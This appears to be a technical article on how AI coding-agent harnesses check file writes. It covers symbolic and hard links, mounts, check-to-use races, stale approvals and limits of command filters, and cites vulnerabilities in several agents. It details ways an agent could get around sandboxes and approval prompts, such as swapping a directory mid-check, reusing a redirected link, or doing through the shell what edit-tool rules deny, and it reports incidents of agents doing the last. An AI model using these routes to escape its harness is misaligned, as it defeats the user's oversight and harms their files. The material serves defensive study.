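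A checker also has to resolve the paths in the rules. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268, a Claude Code deny rule for a linked directory such as `/etc` didn't cover requests that used the directory's real path. This mistake is harder to notice with a deny rule than with an allow rule. If `/home/ana/shop` were a link to `/work/shop` and the checker resolved only the requested paths, an allow rule for `/home/ana/shop` would match nothing and Ana would notice at once. A deny rule for `/home/ana/shop/.env` would also match nothing, but she might not notice until the agent had overwritten the file.

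### Files that do not exist yet

Agents often create files, but the usual functions for finding a canonical path return an error if the file is missing. Commey's system instead resolves the part of the path that exists, following its symbolic links. It then adds the missing components exactly as written and rejects any `..` among them. For `logs/2026/today.txt`, where the directory `2026` doesn't exist, this correctly gives `/var/log/shop/2026/today.txt`, which is outside Ana's project.

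A checker can easily mishandle a link whose target doesn't exist. Suppose `export.csv` in Ana's project links to a missing file in her home directory. A checker that follows the link, gets an error and treats `export.csv` as a new file will approve the path. The system then follows the link and creates the file in Ana's home directory.

In OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.25, the first write through a symbolic link to a missing file outside the workspace could pass the workspace check and create that file, according to OSV's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026). Version 2026.2.26 resolves the missing target before checking whether it is inside the workspace, and still allows links that stay within the project.

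Cursor had a more general version of the problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549*, the agent tried to resolve the canonical path before each write, but if this failed, it wrote to the original path without asking for approval. Resolution could fail, for example, because the target didn't exist or the agent lacked permission to read the path. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0. When resolution fails, the safe response is to refuse the write, because the checker has no reliable path to compare. Anthropic says Claude Code's file tools refuse in such cases, for example when links form a loop.

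### Whose file did the user approve?

If a harness asks the user before writing, the user's approval is also a check on a name, and that check can fail. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, describes tests of six coding assistants in a project that contained a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine. All six could follow the link and write to its target. Several showed the user only the link's harmless name, and others wrote before the user could decide.

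| Assistant | What happened in Wiz's test | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked for approval under the link's name | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |
| Cursor | Showed the change under the link's name | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Asked for approval under the link's name | Fixed in May 2026 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered to undo | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
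| Windsurf | Wrote first, then asked the user to accept or reject | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Augment | Wrote without asking | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

In the Claude Code test, the model identified the link's real target in its reasoning, but the approval dialog showed only the link, so the person deciding whether to approve didn't see the target.

Anthropic rejected the report on the grounds that users must confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts working there, and that the user in Wiz's scenario also approved the edit. Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If the dialog names one file and the write changes another, the user hasn't had a chance to make a meaningful decision about the second.

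Anthropic's argument is partly persuasive, because a malicious project can do harm without any links. For example, its build scripts and tests run with the user's privileges if the user starts them. But trusting a directory doesn't obviously mean agreeing to changes outside it. The dialog can also mislead someone whose project contains no malicious files. Ana may have forgotten where `logs` leads, and a dialog that shows only `logs/today.txt` won't remind her.

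The vendors' responses only weakly support either side. Wiz writes that most of them treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six had released fixes by the time of publication.

Claude Code's history is also less clear than "rejected" suggests. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that a warning about symbolic links had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Anthropic said the warning came from an internal review. But Wiz's summary lists a later version, 2.1.42, so the release date alone doesn't show whether the warning appeared in Wiz's test. Wiz confirms that versions 2.1.173 and later resolve links and warn before writing to sensitive files.

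Anthropic and Wiz now largely agree on what the approval dialog should show. Wiz recommends that harnesses resolve links before asking for approval, clearly mark any write outside the workspace, and wait for an answer before changing the disk. According to Anthropic, when a link takes a write outside the working directories and Claude Code asks for approval, the prompt names the path the write resolves to. Commey's system also shows the resolved operation and ties the approval to that file, so the agent can't use it for a different one.

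### Mounts

A mount makes the contents of a filesystem available at a directory. Linux can also make an existing directory available in a second place, using a bind mount. In Ana's project, `data` is a bind mount of `/srv/prices`, so writing to `data/today.csv` changes `/srv/prices/today.csv`. Resolving the first path doesn't reveal this, because the path contains no link and both paths are canonical.

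A checker can find mount points in the system's list of mounts. Comparing device numbers, which identify filesystems, is simpler but misses bind mounts that connect two directories on the same filesystem. Creating a mount normally requires administrator privileges, so an agent is less likely to create one than a symbolic link. A mount inside a project may be deliberate, in which case the policy has to state whether the agent may write there.

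Mounts are especially common in containers, which give a group of processes its own view of the filesystem. The path `/data/cart.py` can refer to one file inside a container and another on the machine that runs it, so the checker has to resolve a path in the environment where the write will happen.

According to OSV's *GHSA-h9xm-j4qg-fvpg* (2026), OpenClaw's `apply_patch` resolved paths for its sandbox but didn't consistently apply the workspace check to mounted paths, so a patch could change files in a writable mount outside the workspace. The flaw affected only users who had turned on several optional settings. Version 2026.2.23 made `apply_patch` use the same check as the other file tools. The advisory describes `apply_patch` as off by default, whereas Kennedy writes that it was on by default in the earlier versions with the `..` flaw, so it is hard to tell how many installations that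 earlier flaw exposed.

### Why canonical paths do not settle hard links

Resolving a path reveals where a symbolic link leads, but not which other names a hard-linked file has.

Let i be a stored file, and let N(i) be the set of all its canonical paths. If a program changes the file in place, every path in N(i) belongs to W, so the policy requires

N(i) ⊆ A.

For Ana's notes, N(i) contains `/home/ana/shop/notes.txt` and `/home/ana/notes.txt`. Only the first is in the permitted set A, so the policy forbids the write. A checker that resolves `notes.txt` obtains only the first path, so its computed write set Ŵ is too small and it accepts the edit. GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026) records this failure in OpenClaw, where a hard link in the workspace could give access to a file outside it, even if the user had restricted the tools to the workspace. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25.

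The inode stores the number of hard links to the file, which helps a little. If the count is 1 and no mount provides another route, the canonical path is the only member of N(i), and checking it is enough. If the count is 2, the file has another name on the same filesystem, but the inode doesn't record where. To find it, the checker would have to search every directory on that filesystem, including some that it may not have permission to read. Sometimes searching only the project is enough. If the checker finds as many names there as the link count and all of them are in A, the write is safe; otherwise, it has to refuse or ask.

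The effect of an edit also depends on how the tool writes. If it opens `notes.txt` and changes the contents in place, `/home/ana/notes.txt` changes too. If it instead creates a new file and renames it to `notes.txt`, the project's entry refers to the new file, while `/home/ana/notes.txt` keeps the old contents. Commey's system writes files the second way, which protects the file outside the project but also breaks a link that someone may have made on purpose. An agent could still read the keys in `.env` through a hard link with a different name, so the system requires approval before it reads a file with more than one link.

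An edit tool can follow these precautions, but a program that the agent starts may write in place. Commey initially missed the corresponding problem with reading. His system required approval for direct reads of hard-linked files, but the macOS sandbox around other programs compared only names, so a program could read `.env` through an existing hard link without approval. The system now scans the workspace before starting any program and refuses to start it if a regular file there has more than one link.

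The scan takes longer as the project grows, and it finds many harmless links. For example, when Git clones a repository from another directory on the same machine, it can save space by hard-linking the files that contain the project's history. Under this rule, the agent can't run any tests in the clone until someone replaces the links with separate copies.

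## Why can a write go wrong after a correct check?

A write can reach the wrong file even after a checker has resolved every link and compared the canonical path with every rule, because the path may lead somewhere else by the time the write happens. Security researchers call this a check-to-use race, or TOCTOU (time of check to time of use).

### Resolve, decide, write

Suppose the agent wants to save a sales summary as `out/report.txt`, and `out` is an ordinary directory in Ana's project. A deployment script that Ana started earlier is still running. After the check but before the write, it replaces `out` with a symbolic link to `/var/www/shop`, the directory her web server publishes.

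| Time | Harness | Ana's script | Where `out/report.txt` leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Resolves the path | | `/home/ana/shop/out/report.txt` |
| t₂ | Compares the result with the rules and allows the write | | `/home/ana/shop/out/report.txt` |
| After t₂ | | Replaces `out` with the link | `/var/www/shop/report.txt` |
| t₃ | Opens the path and writes | | `/var/www/shop/report.txt` |

Let f(p, t) be the file that path p leads to at time t. The harness has established that

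f(p, t₁) ∈ A,

but the policy requires

f(p, t₃) ∈ A.

The computed write set contains f(p, t₁) and the actual write set contains f(p, t₃), so the checker is sound only if nothing changes what p resolves to between t₁ and t₃. That interval may be less than a millisecond if the harness decides automatically, but if it asks Ana, the interval lasts until she answers.

Ana's script caused the error by accident, but an agent following injected instructions could cause it deliberately by starting a program that keeps changing the project while the harness handles the agent's next request.

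### Two conditions for a race

*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) studied Unix programs that ran with administrator privileges on behalf of ordinary users. A typical program checked whether the user was allowed to write to a file, then opened the file by name. A user who could replace the file between these two steps could make the program write to a protected file, such as the system's password file.

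Such a race requires two conditions. The programming condition is that the program refers to a file twice and at least one of these references looks up a path again. The environmental condition is that someone untrusted can change where the path leads between the two references.

A program can avoid the programming condition by using a file descriptor, a number the system assigns when a process opens a file or directory. The descriptor refers to the opened object itself, so renaming the object or putting a link in its place doesn't redirect the descriptor. If the program checks and writes through the same descriptor, both steps concern the same file.

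The environmental condition depends on every component of the path. For a path d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f, Bishop and Dilger prove that

w(d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(d₁) ∨ w(d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(dₙ) ∨ w(f),

where w(x) is true if an untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval, and ∨ means "or". A single replaceable directory is therefore enough.

In 1996, administrators could often make w false with file permissions, because the attacker and the privileged program belonged to different users. This doesn't work for Ana, because the agent's programs run under her account and can replace any directory that she can. A sandbox limits these replacements to the workspace, but the agent must be able to change the workspace to do its job. The harness therefore has to keep a handle to the object it checked, or make sure that none of the agent's programs runs between the check and the write.

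These races are hard to find by reading code. Bishop and Dilger's prototype reported 24 suspicious intervals in the mail program sendmail, and they judged 5 of them to be real. One of the five could let a user change the permissions on another user's file. The developers fixed it in version 8.7 by changing permissions through a descriptor instead of a path. Bishop and Dilger also showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it contains an exploitable race of this kind.

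### Why resolving the path first does not help

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the same problem in Janus, a sandbox that resembles a modern harness. When a program asked the operating system to open a file, Janus paused the request, checked the path against its policy, and then allowed or refused it. After Janus allowed a request, other programs in the sandbox could change the filesystem before the operating system opened the file.

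Developers of such tools often tried to solve this by resolving the path and passing the canonical path to the system. That fails because another program can replace a directory in the canonical path with a link after the tool has resolved it.

Garfinkel describes further attempts, each of which left a gap. Forbidding programs to create links to protected files did not cover links that already existed. Forbidding them to create or rename any link still let them rename a directory that contained one. The `O_NOFOLLOW` flag, which makes opening a link fail, applied only to the last component of the path, so an earlier directory could still be a link.

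Garfinkel concluded that forbidding individual operations would not solve the problem in general. A program can open files safely if it follows the path one component at a time and checks each step from a position that other processes can't change. A trusted proxy can also do this for programs that don't. A harness's edit tool is already such a proxy for the model, so the harness's developers can add safe opening in one place. The shell tool has no such place, because the programs it starts open their own files.

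### How Codex moved the write into the sandbox

Before Codex ran shell calls to `apply_patch` in the sandbox, it could approve and apply a patch automatically if the policy allowed writes to every path listed in the patch. In *fix*, a change to Codex dated 30 July 2025, Bolin explained why this check was inadequate and why a more thorough one wouldn't solve the problem.

The check missed symbolic and hard links. Codex could have traced the symbolic links, but to handle hard links it would still have had to search for each file's other names, which could be slow. Even after a successful search, another process could change the files before Codex wrote to them.

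Bolin therefore made Codex run its patch program as a separate process inside the user's chosen sandbox, like any other shell command. The sandbox's limits apply when the program opens each file, so a link that appeared after an earlier check doesn't help an attacker.

The change depends on how the sandbox treats links. Bolin tested this on macOS and Linux with a small script and acknowledged that a proper integration test was still needed. The script could be adapted to test hard links, but he gives no separate result for them in his message. Hard links need separate treatment on macOS because Commey found that the sandbox there misses existing ones, such as Ana's `notes.txt`. The sandbox can still stop a program from making a new hard link to a protected file, since macOS treats this as a write to the original.

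### Holding on to the checked file

An edit tool that stays outside the sandbox can avoid the race by keeping file descriptors open from the check to the write. To edit `src/cart.py`, it opens `/home/ana/shop` and then opens `src` relative to that directory's descriptor, with `O_NOFOLLOW` set so that the call fails if `src` is a symbolic link. It opens `cart.py` relative to the descriptor for `src` in the same way, checks the opened file and writes through the same descriptor. If another process replaces `src` after the tool has opened it, the tool's descriptor still refers to the original directory.

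The tool uses `openat`, which opens a path relative to a directory, to open one component at a time. `O_NOFOLLOW` on each call therefore covers the whole path. The tool must also reject `..`, which would take it back up the tree.

Linux 5.6 introduced `openat2`, which can apply restrictions to the entire path in one call. According to the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step leads outside the starting directory. It allows relative links that stay inside but rejects all absolute links, even those that point back into the directory. Another flag, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, treats the starting directory as the root of the filesystem, so an absolute link to `/var/log/shop` would lead to `var/log/shop` inside Ana's project. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is usually the better choice for an edit tool, because it gives a clear error where `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` could allow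 a write to an unexpected place.

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` also handles directories that move during the lookup. If the system can't establish that a `..` stayed inside the starting directory, it returns an error and the tool may try again. The tool mustn't fall back to an ordinary open, because that would bring back the race.

The Go programming language offers a more portable version. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) introduces `os.Root`, a type that represents an open directory and whose methods block access to anything outside it. Like `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, it permits links that stay inside the directory. Its Unix version uses `openat` and related calls.

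| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `O_NOFOLLOW` with a full path | The last component is not a symbolic link | Links earlier in the path |
| `openat` with `O_NOFOLLOW` at each step, and no `..` | The lookup follows no symbolic links | Hard links and mounts; harmless links also fail |
| `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Every step stays below the starting directory | Rules for individual files, hard links and mounts |
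| `openat2` with `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | The lookup follows no symbolic links | `..`, absolute paths, hard links and mounts, unless combined with other restrictions |
| `os.Root` on Unix | Neither `..` nor a symbolic link leads outside the directory | Rules for individual files, hard links and mounts |

None of these methods enforces Ana's whole policy. The link `sample.cfg` leads to `.env`, which is inside the project, so `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `os.Root` allow it. The harness could reject all symbolic links and compare the path with its rules, but it would still have to check the link count to catch hard links. Another `openat2` flag, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, blocks paths that cross mounts, including bind mounts. The Linux man-pages recommend making the restrictions on symbolic links and mounts configurable unless a program needs them for a specific security purpose, because symbolic links and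 mounts are both common.

The guarantee of `os.Root` also depends on the platform. When Go runs on Node.js, it has no equivalent of `openat`, and Neil warns that symbolic links can still cause races there. An early proposal for Go would have returned an "unsupported" error on such platforms, because falling back to file names seemed potentially hazardous. The released version works there with weaker protection, so harness developers can't assume that using `os.Root` prevents these races.

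### What happened when Commey removed the defences

Commey's agent system originally had the gap that Garfinkel had described two decades earlier. When it read a file, it opened the canonical path with `O_NOFOLLOW`, which rejects a symbolic link only in the last component of the path. Between the check and the read, a program left running by an earlier request could replace a directory in the workspace with a symbolic link.

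Commey added two defences. The system now opens the path one component at a time and, for a read, checks that it has reached the same inode as before. It also prevents the programs it starts from creating other processes, so none of the agent's code can remain active in the background during a later request. Commey then tried the directory swap ten times in each of four configurations:

| Component-by-component opening | Ban on creating processes | Successful swaps |
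|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10 of 10 |
| Off | On | 0 of 10 |
| On | Off | 0 of 10 |
| On | On | 0 of 10 |

The results match Bishop and Dilger's analysis, since safe opening removes the programming condition and the process ban removes the environmental one. The race needs both conditions, which is a better reason to trust the defences than the trial results. Ten trials are too few to rule out occasional failures. If a swap succeeded one time in four, ten trials would still show no success about 6% of the time. The trials also cover only one kind of race.

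Writing is harder to protect than reading. The system renames a new file over the target, which replaces any symbolic link there instead of following it. But it compares the existing file with the approved one in one system call and replaces it in the next. Commey's argument that this is safe depends on the system handling one request at a time while none of the agent's programs are running. Ana's editor could still save the file between the two calls, and the agent's version would then overwrite her changes. The ban on starting other programs also interferes with compilers and build tools, which often need to do so.

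### Approvals that go out of date

Waiting for a user's approval lengthens the interval between the check and the write from microseconds to minutes, and the agent may be able to keep working during that time. If the harness looks up the requested path again after the approval, it may write to a different file from the one whose canonical path the user saw.

In an early version of Commey's system, an approval was valid for any request with the same tool and arguments. A reviewer could approve reading a test certificate through a link, and the link could then be redirected to `.env`. The path in the request was the same, so the approval still matched. Commey fixed this by recording the resolved file with the approval. When the agent uses the approval, the system resolves the path again and refuses the request if the file has changed. If the approved action creates a file, the record states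 that the file didn't exist.

Git needs a broader record, because a commit saves whatever is in Git's index when the command runs. Suppose Ana has told the harness to ask before each commit, and she approves one that contains only the rounding fix. If the agent then adds another file to the index before the command runs, the approved command will commit that file too. Commey found the same flaw in his system, where a commit could include a file that the reviewer had never seen.

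Commey's system now also ties Git approvals to the current commit, the current branch, a file in which Git lists other branches and tags, and the index. It refuses forms of the commit command that take content directly from the project files, since that content could change after the review. Each approval expires after ten minutes and works only once. When Commey stopped tying approvals to files and repository state but still required identical arguments, both attacks succeeded again.

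The record doesn't cover everything Git commands use. A merge may depend on another branch that has moved since the review, and a reset can overwrite project files whose current contents aren't in the record. Commey therefore claims the full guarantee only for commits. For a merge, the harness would also have to record the commit the other branch pointed to.

### The interval before a sandbox starts

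The same problem can affect the limits of a sandbox. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, describes a gap between when the user approves a directory and when the sandbox is created. On Linux, Zed uses bubblewrap to give each command its own view of the filesystem, in which the approved directories are writable.

Suppose Ana approves write access to a project subdirectory. If another of the agent's processes replaces the subdirectory with a link before Zed passes the path to bubblewrap, bubblewrap could mount the link's target instead. The agent could then write to a directory Ana hadn't approved, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Zed writes that, without protection, a malicious agent could gain write access to any directory it could read.

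Zed says the interval is a few hundred microseconds but doesn't consider that a defence, because an attacker can keep trying and only has to succeed once. Zed also says its sandbox detects the change and refuses to run the command, but doesn't explain how the detection works. A harness could also open the directory before showing the prompt and use that descriptor for the mount, so that the prompt and the mount refer to the same directory.

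According to its documentation, Zed lets users grant access for a single action or for the rest of the current conversation. The longer grant saves them from repeated questions, but the directory must still be the one they approved each time a new sandbox uses the grant.

### When only one of the writers is in the sandbox

Claude Code's edit tools and shell commands can have different privileges. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) describes a flaw that arose from this difference. The sandbox let a process create a symbolic link to a location outside the workspace but stopped it from writing through the link. When Claude Code later wrote to a path that passed through the link, its unsandboxed process followed the link and wrote outside the workspace without asking the user.

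The sandboxed process could use a symbolic link to choose a destination outside the workspace, but it couldn't write there itself. Claude Code could, but wouldn't have done so without the link. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), the entry for the same flaw, classifies it as a failure to confine paths and a failure to handle symbolic links. Exploiting it doesn't require precise timing, since the link can be in place long before Claude Code writes.

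According to the GitHub Advisory Database, reliably exploiting the flaw required untrusted content in the model's context, so that prompt injection could lead the model to run the sandboxed code. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 10.0 out of 10 under version 3 of the standard scoring system and 7.7 under version 4. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64.

Codex's change for `apply_patch` avoids this combination by putting the program that writes files under the same limits as other shell commands. A program that writes files from outside those limits must treat every directory in the workspace as one that an attacker may have changed, and open files accordingly. Zed has a division similar to Claude Code's. Zed says its sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not its edit tool.

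### How often do agents leave such gaps?

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured a broader kind of race, in which an agent reads something with one tool call and relies on it in a later call. They took 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks for testing agents. They examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and judged that 56 of the tasks contained a possible race.

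They then tested three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request only reduced the number of plans with a possible race from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own sequences and 14% of those in the sequences the agent planned. The third defence combined pairs of calls into one tool, so the model didn't have to produce another response between them.

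With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight of the 66 tasks to about five. The average interval between the vulnerable calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, which is still hundreds of times longer than the interval Zed treats as unsafe. Lilienthal and Hong describe the combined calls as atomic, meaning that nothing can intervene, but running two operations quickly doesn't by itself prevent another process from acting between them.

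These percentages don't estimate how often a coding agent writes to the wrong file. The tasks didn't involve patches, and the researchers counted opportunities for a race instead of successful attacks. Search-and-replace edits also have some protection that the simulated tools may lack. If Ana changes a line after the agent has read it, the edit fails because it can't find the old text. This catches many changes to a file's contents, but it doesn't catch a link to another file that contains the same text.

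In the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) found only two papers devoted to these races in agents. One is by Lilienthal and Hong, and the other is a later study of ten open-source browser agents, in which a web page could change between the agent's plan and its action. Neither paper measured races in file edits, so Commey's directory-swap trials, published three months after the survey, are more directly relevant to coding agents, though there were only forty.

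## Can the files a script will write be found by reading it?

A script produces the paths of the files it will change as it runs, so its text doesn't list them. The harness has to decide whether to run the script based only on that text, or sometimes only on the command that starts it.

### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of file misuse by agents, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports came from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11). They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

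The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand and defined a set of labels for the causes. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100. They also reviewed its output by hand, refining the definitions as they went.

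One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap:

| Cause | Reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harness, in total | 218 | At least one protection failed or didn't suit the task |
| Shell commands outside the edit-tool rules | 77 | The harness denied an action through an edit tool, and the agent did the same thing through the shell |
| Filters blind to effects | 52 | The filter judged the text of a command and missed what it did |
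| Unsuitable sandbox | 41 | The sandbox blocked legitimate work or left valuable files exposed |
| Model, in total | 168 | The model chose a wrong action, disregarded instructions or followed injected ones |
| User review, in total | 105 | The user's approval didn't work as a check |
| Automatic approval | 80 | The user had turned the questions off |
| Uninformative approval | 31 | The prompt showed a command but not its effects |

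These figures can't show how often agents do harm, because nobody counted the sessions that went well and people rarely report them. Dramatic losses and products with public issue trackers are probably overrepresented. Claude Code has 97 reports and Gemini CLI has 32, but that difference may largely reflect how many people use each one. The 218 reports that involve the harness also include weaknesses that may never have hurt anyone. The study does establish that these failures happen outside the laboratory and in many products.

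### Why command filters miss effects

A filter checks a command's text, which is a poor guide to its effects. A rule against the usual command for deleting files doesn't cover other programs and library functions that delete them. An allowed program may also write a file or start another program if given different arguments.

Developers have responded by adding more rules. Codex's default rules are 4,700 lines of code, and VS Code Copilot's are 5,600. The added rules catch more of the common mistakes, but every new program on the machine brings new ways to write a file.

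The user who reads an approval prompt has the same difficulty. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an agent in Codex had to replace a word in a file outside the project. It produced a compound command that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt included an option to skip approval for in-place edits with that program, which would have allowed such edits to any file. A rule for the exact command would have been of little use, because the agent was unlikely to produce the same text again. Short commands can be even less informative. Approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, authorises whatever `setup.py` contains.

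The obvious improvement is to read `setup.py` as well and work out Ŵ, the computed write set, from the code.

### Why no checker is right about every program

No procedure can always tell from a program's code whether running it would write to `.env`. Anyone who had such a procedure could use it to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work established that no procedure can do this for every program.

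Let Q be any program that only calculates and never touches a file. Build a new program P that does two things in order:

1. run Q;
2. write a line to `.env`.

If Q stops, P goes on to the second step and writes to `.env`. If Q runs for ever, P never gets that far and writes nothing. Therefore

P writes to `.env` ⇔ Q stops.

To find out whether Q stops, one would only have to write down P, without running it, and give its text to D. This would work for every Q, which contradicts Turing's result, so D can't exist. (If Q could touch files, it might write to `.env` itself and then run for ever, and the equivalence would fail. Excluding such programs costs nothing, because the halting problem is already unsolvable for programs that only calculate.)

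Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem says that no procedure can decide, for every program, a property that depends only on what the program computes, unless the property is true of all programs or of none. If the files a program writes count as part of its output, writing to `.env` is such a property, since some programs do it and others don't. A filter can easily check whether a program contains the text `.env`, because that depends on how the program is written and Rice's theorem doesn't apply, but Ana's policy is about whether the program writes to the file.

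Real computers have finite memory, and harnesses usually stop a command after a time limit. With a limit of two minutes, the question becomes decidable in principle, because a checker can simulate the program for two minutes and watch what it does. But the simulation has to reproduce the disk, the environment and every other program the script calls. The checker is then running the script in a copy of the machine, which may be a good idea, but it isn't predicting the script's effects by reading it.

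### What the proof leaves possible

The proof rules out a checker that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will write to `.env`. A sound checker only has to be right when it reports that a program can't write there. When it reports that a program may write there, it can be wrong, which is called over-approximation. For the program P from the proof, a sound checker can find the write in step 2 and report that P may write to `.env` without determining whether Q ever stops.

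How much a checker has to overestimate depends on what it knows about the situation in which the script will run. Let W(P, s) be the set of files that script P writes when it starts in state s, where s includes the disk, the variables and any input. The checker seldom knows s exactly. If S is the set of states that it considers possible, a sound checker needs

W(P, s) ⊆ Ŵ for every s in S.

Better information makes S smaller, which can make Ŵ smaller too. But if the checker wrongly excludes the real state from S, the guarantee no longer holds.

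### A script that writes ten files

Suppose Ana's project has a build script that writes ten catalogue pages:

```
for i in 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10; do
  echo "Catalogue page $i" > "$OUT/page-$i.html"
done
```

The directory comes from the variable `OUT`, which the script doesn't set itself. Let V be the set of values that `OUT` may have. Leaving links and mounts aside,

Ŵ = { v/page-i.html : v ∈ V and 1 ≤ i ≤ 10 }.

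The decision under Ana's policy depends on V:

| What the checker knows about `OUT` | Computed write set | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It is `/home/ana/shop/build` | Ten files in `build` | Accept |
| It is either `build` or `dist` in the project | 20 files, of which the script will write ten | Accept |
| It is `build` or some directory below it | The ten names in any of those directories | Accept |
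| It is the project directory or some directory below it | The ten names anywhere in the project, including `.git` | Refuse or ask |
| Nothing | The ten names in any directory on the machine | Refuse or ask |

The checker can work with the fact that `OUT` is somewhere in `build`, although it then has to store Ŵ as a pattern because Ŵ has no fixed size. If `OUT` could be anywhere in the project, that is not enough, because it could be inside `.git`.

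The number of pages matters much less than the directory. If the script read the number of pages from a file, the checker could replace "1 to 10" with "any number". Ŵ would then contain infinitely many names, but all five decisions would stay the same.

One reason to refuse when the checker knows nothing about `OUT` is that the variable could be empty. The script would then try to write `/page-1.html` in the root directory. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a real bug of this kind in the Linux version of Steam, a program for buying and playing games. Steam's updater deleted the contents of a directory named by a variable. In some circumstances the variable was empty, and the updater deleted everything the user had permission to delete.

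A harness can often determine the value of `OUT`, because it starts the process and passes on the environment variables. It could even set `OUT` to `build`, so that the checker has the exact value. This works only if nothing in the script changes the variable later, for instance by loading a settings file. Any bound on `OUT` also has to apply to the canonical path.

### What makes real scripts hard to read

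Ana's script is unusually easy. Before a shell runs a command, it transforms the words in it, a process called expansion. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, describe four stages:

1. The shell replaces a tilde with a home directory, a variable with its value, an arithmetic expression with its result, and a command inside `$(...)` with the output of that command.
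2. It splits the results into separate words, usually at spaces.
3. It replaces patterns such as `*.html` with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks.

The first stage can run any command, so a checker may have to predict one program's output to find the next one's arguments. The second can change the number of files involved. If a variable contains `old pages` and the script uses it unquoted, a command receives two file names instead of one. The third depends on what is on the disk when it runs.

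The POSIX standard leaves some shell behavior open. Greenberg and Blatt count 70 uses of "unspecified" and 17 of "undefined" in the parts that concern the shell. Two shells can therefore run the same script differently, so the checker needs to know which one the harness uses. Parsing is also difficult because, as Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen explain in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, the shell is designed to alternate between reading a piece of the script and running it, whereas a checker has to read the whole script without running any of it.

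Python has no word expansion, but it shares most of the other problems. Both languages can run a string as code with `eval`, and if the string comes from a file or a website, the checker may have no code to read in advance. In Python, importing a module runs the code in it, and the file Python loads depends on the search path and the installed packages. A two-line script can therefore run many thousands of lines of code, some of them in compiled libraries that a checker for Python can't read.

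Both also start other programs. A shell script does most of its work this way, and the programs may be in any language or available only as compiled files. The checker can't analyze them as it does the script, so it needs a separate description of which files each one writes. For a program such as `make` or a test runner, a general description isn't enough, because its effects depend on project files that the agent may have just edited.

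A checker can resolve some of the uncertainty by waiting until the script is running. *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, by Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, describes PaSh-JIT, a system that speeds up scripts by running parts of them in parallel. Expansion makes it hard to analyse a script beforehand, so PaSh-JIT alternates between analysis and execution, using the current state of the shell and the disk to analyse each part. A harness could use the same approach to check each command after its expansion and just before it runs. In Ana's script, the harness would then have the value of `OUT` before the first page is written. However, a refusal can come halfway through a script and leave its work unfinished. Waiting also doesn't help when a program's own code determines which files it opens.

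### What analysis tools can predict

Greenberg and Blatt built Smoosh, a working shell based on a precise mathematical description of the language. It passed all 418 tests in the official POSIX shell suite that don't depend on language and regional settings. Bash failed 4 of them, and dash, the default system shell on Debian and Ubuntu, failed 20. Smoosh also has a symbolic mode, which steps through a script in a simulated system and can leave some values unknown. It shows how expansion works, but it can't run external programs or simulate sending output to a file. Ana's build script does nothing except send output to files, so the symbolic mode couldn't produce Ŵ for it. Greenberg and Blatt present Smoosh mainly as a foundation for others to build script analyses and prove them sound.

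The CoLiS project went further with a narrower set of scripts. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, by Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, examines the scripts that Debian, a Linux distribution, runs with administrator privileges when it installs, updates or removes software. CoLiS translates each script into a simpler language and then executes it symbolically, treating the initial contents of the disk as unknown and recording how each command would change them. The result is a logical relation between the disk's contents before and after the script runs. For example, CoLiS found that one package's script would fail if there was a directory in place of a certain configuration file, because the script used a command that can't remove directories.

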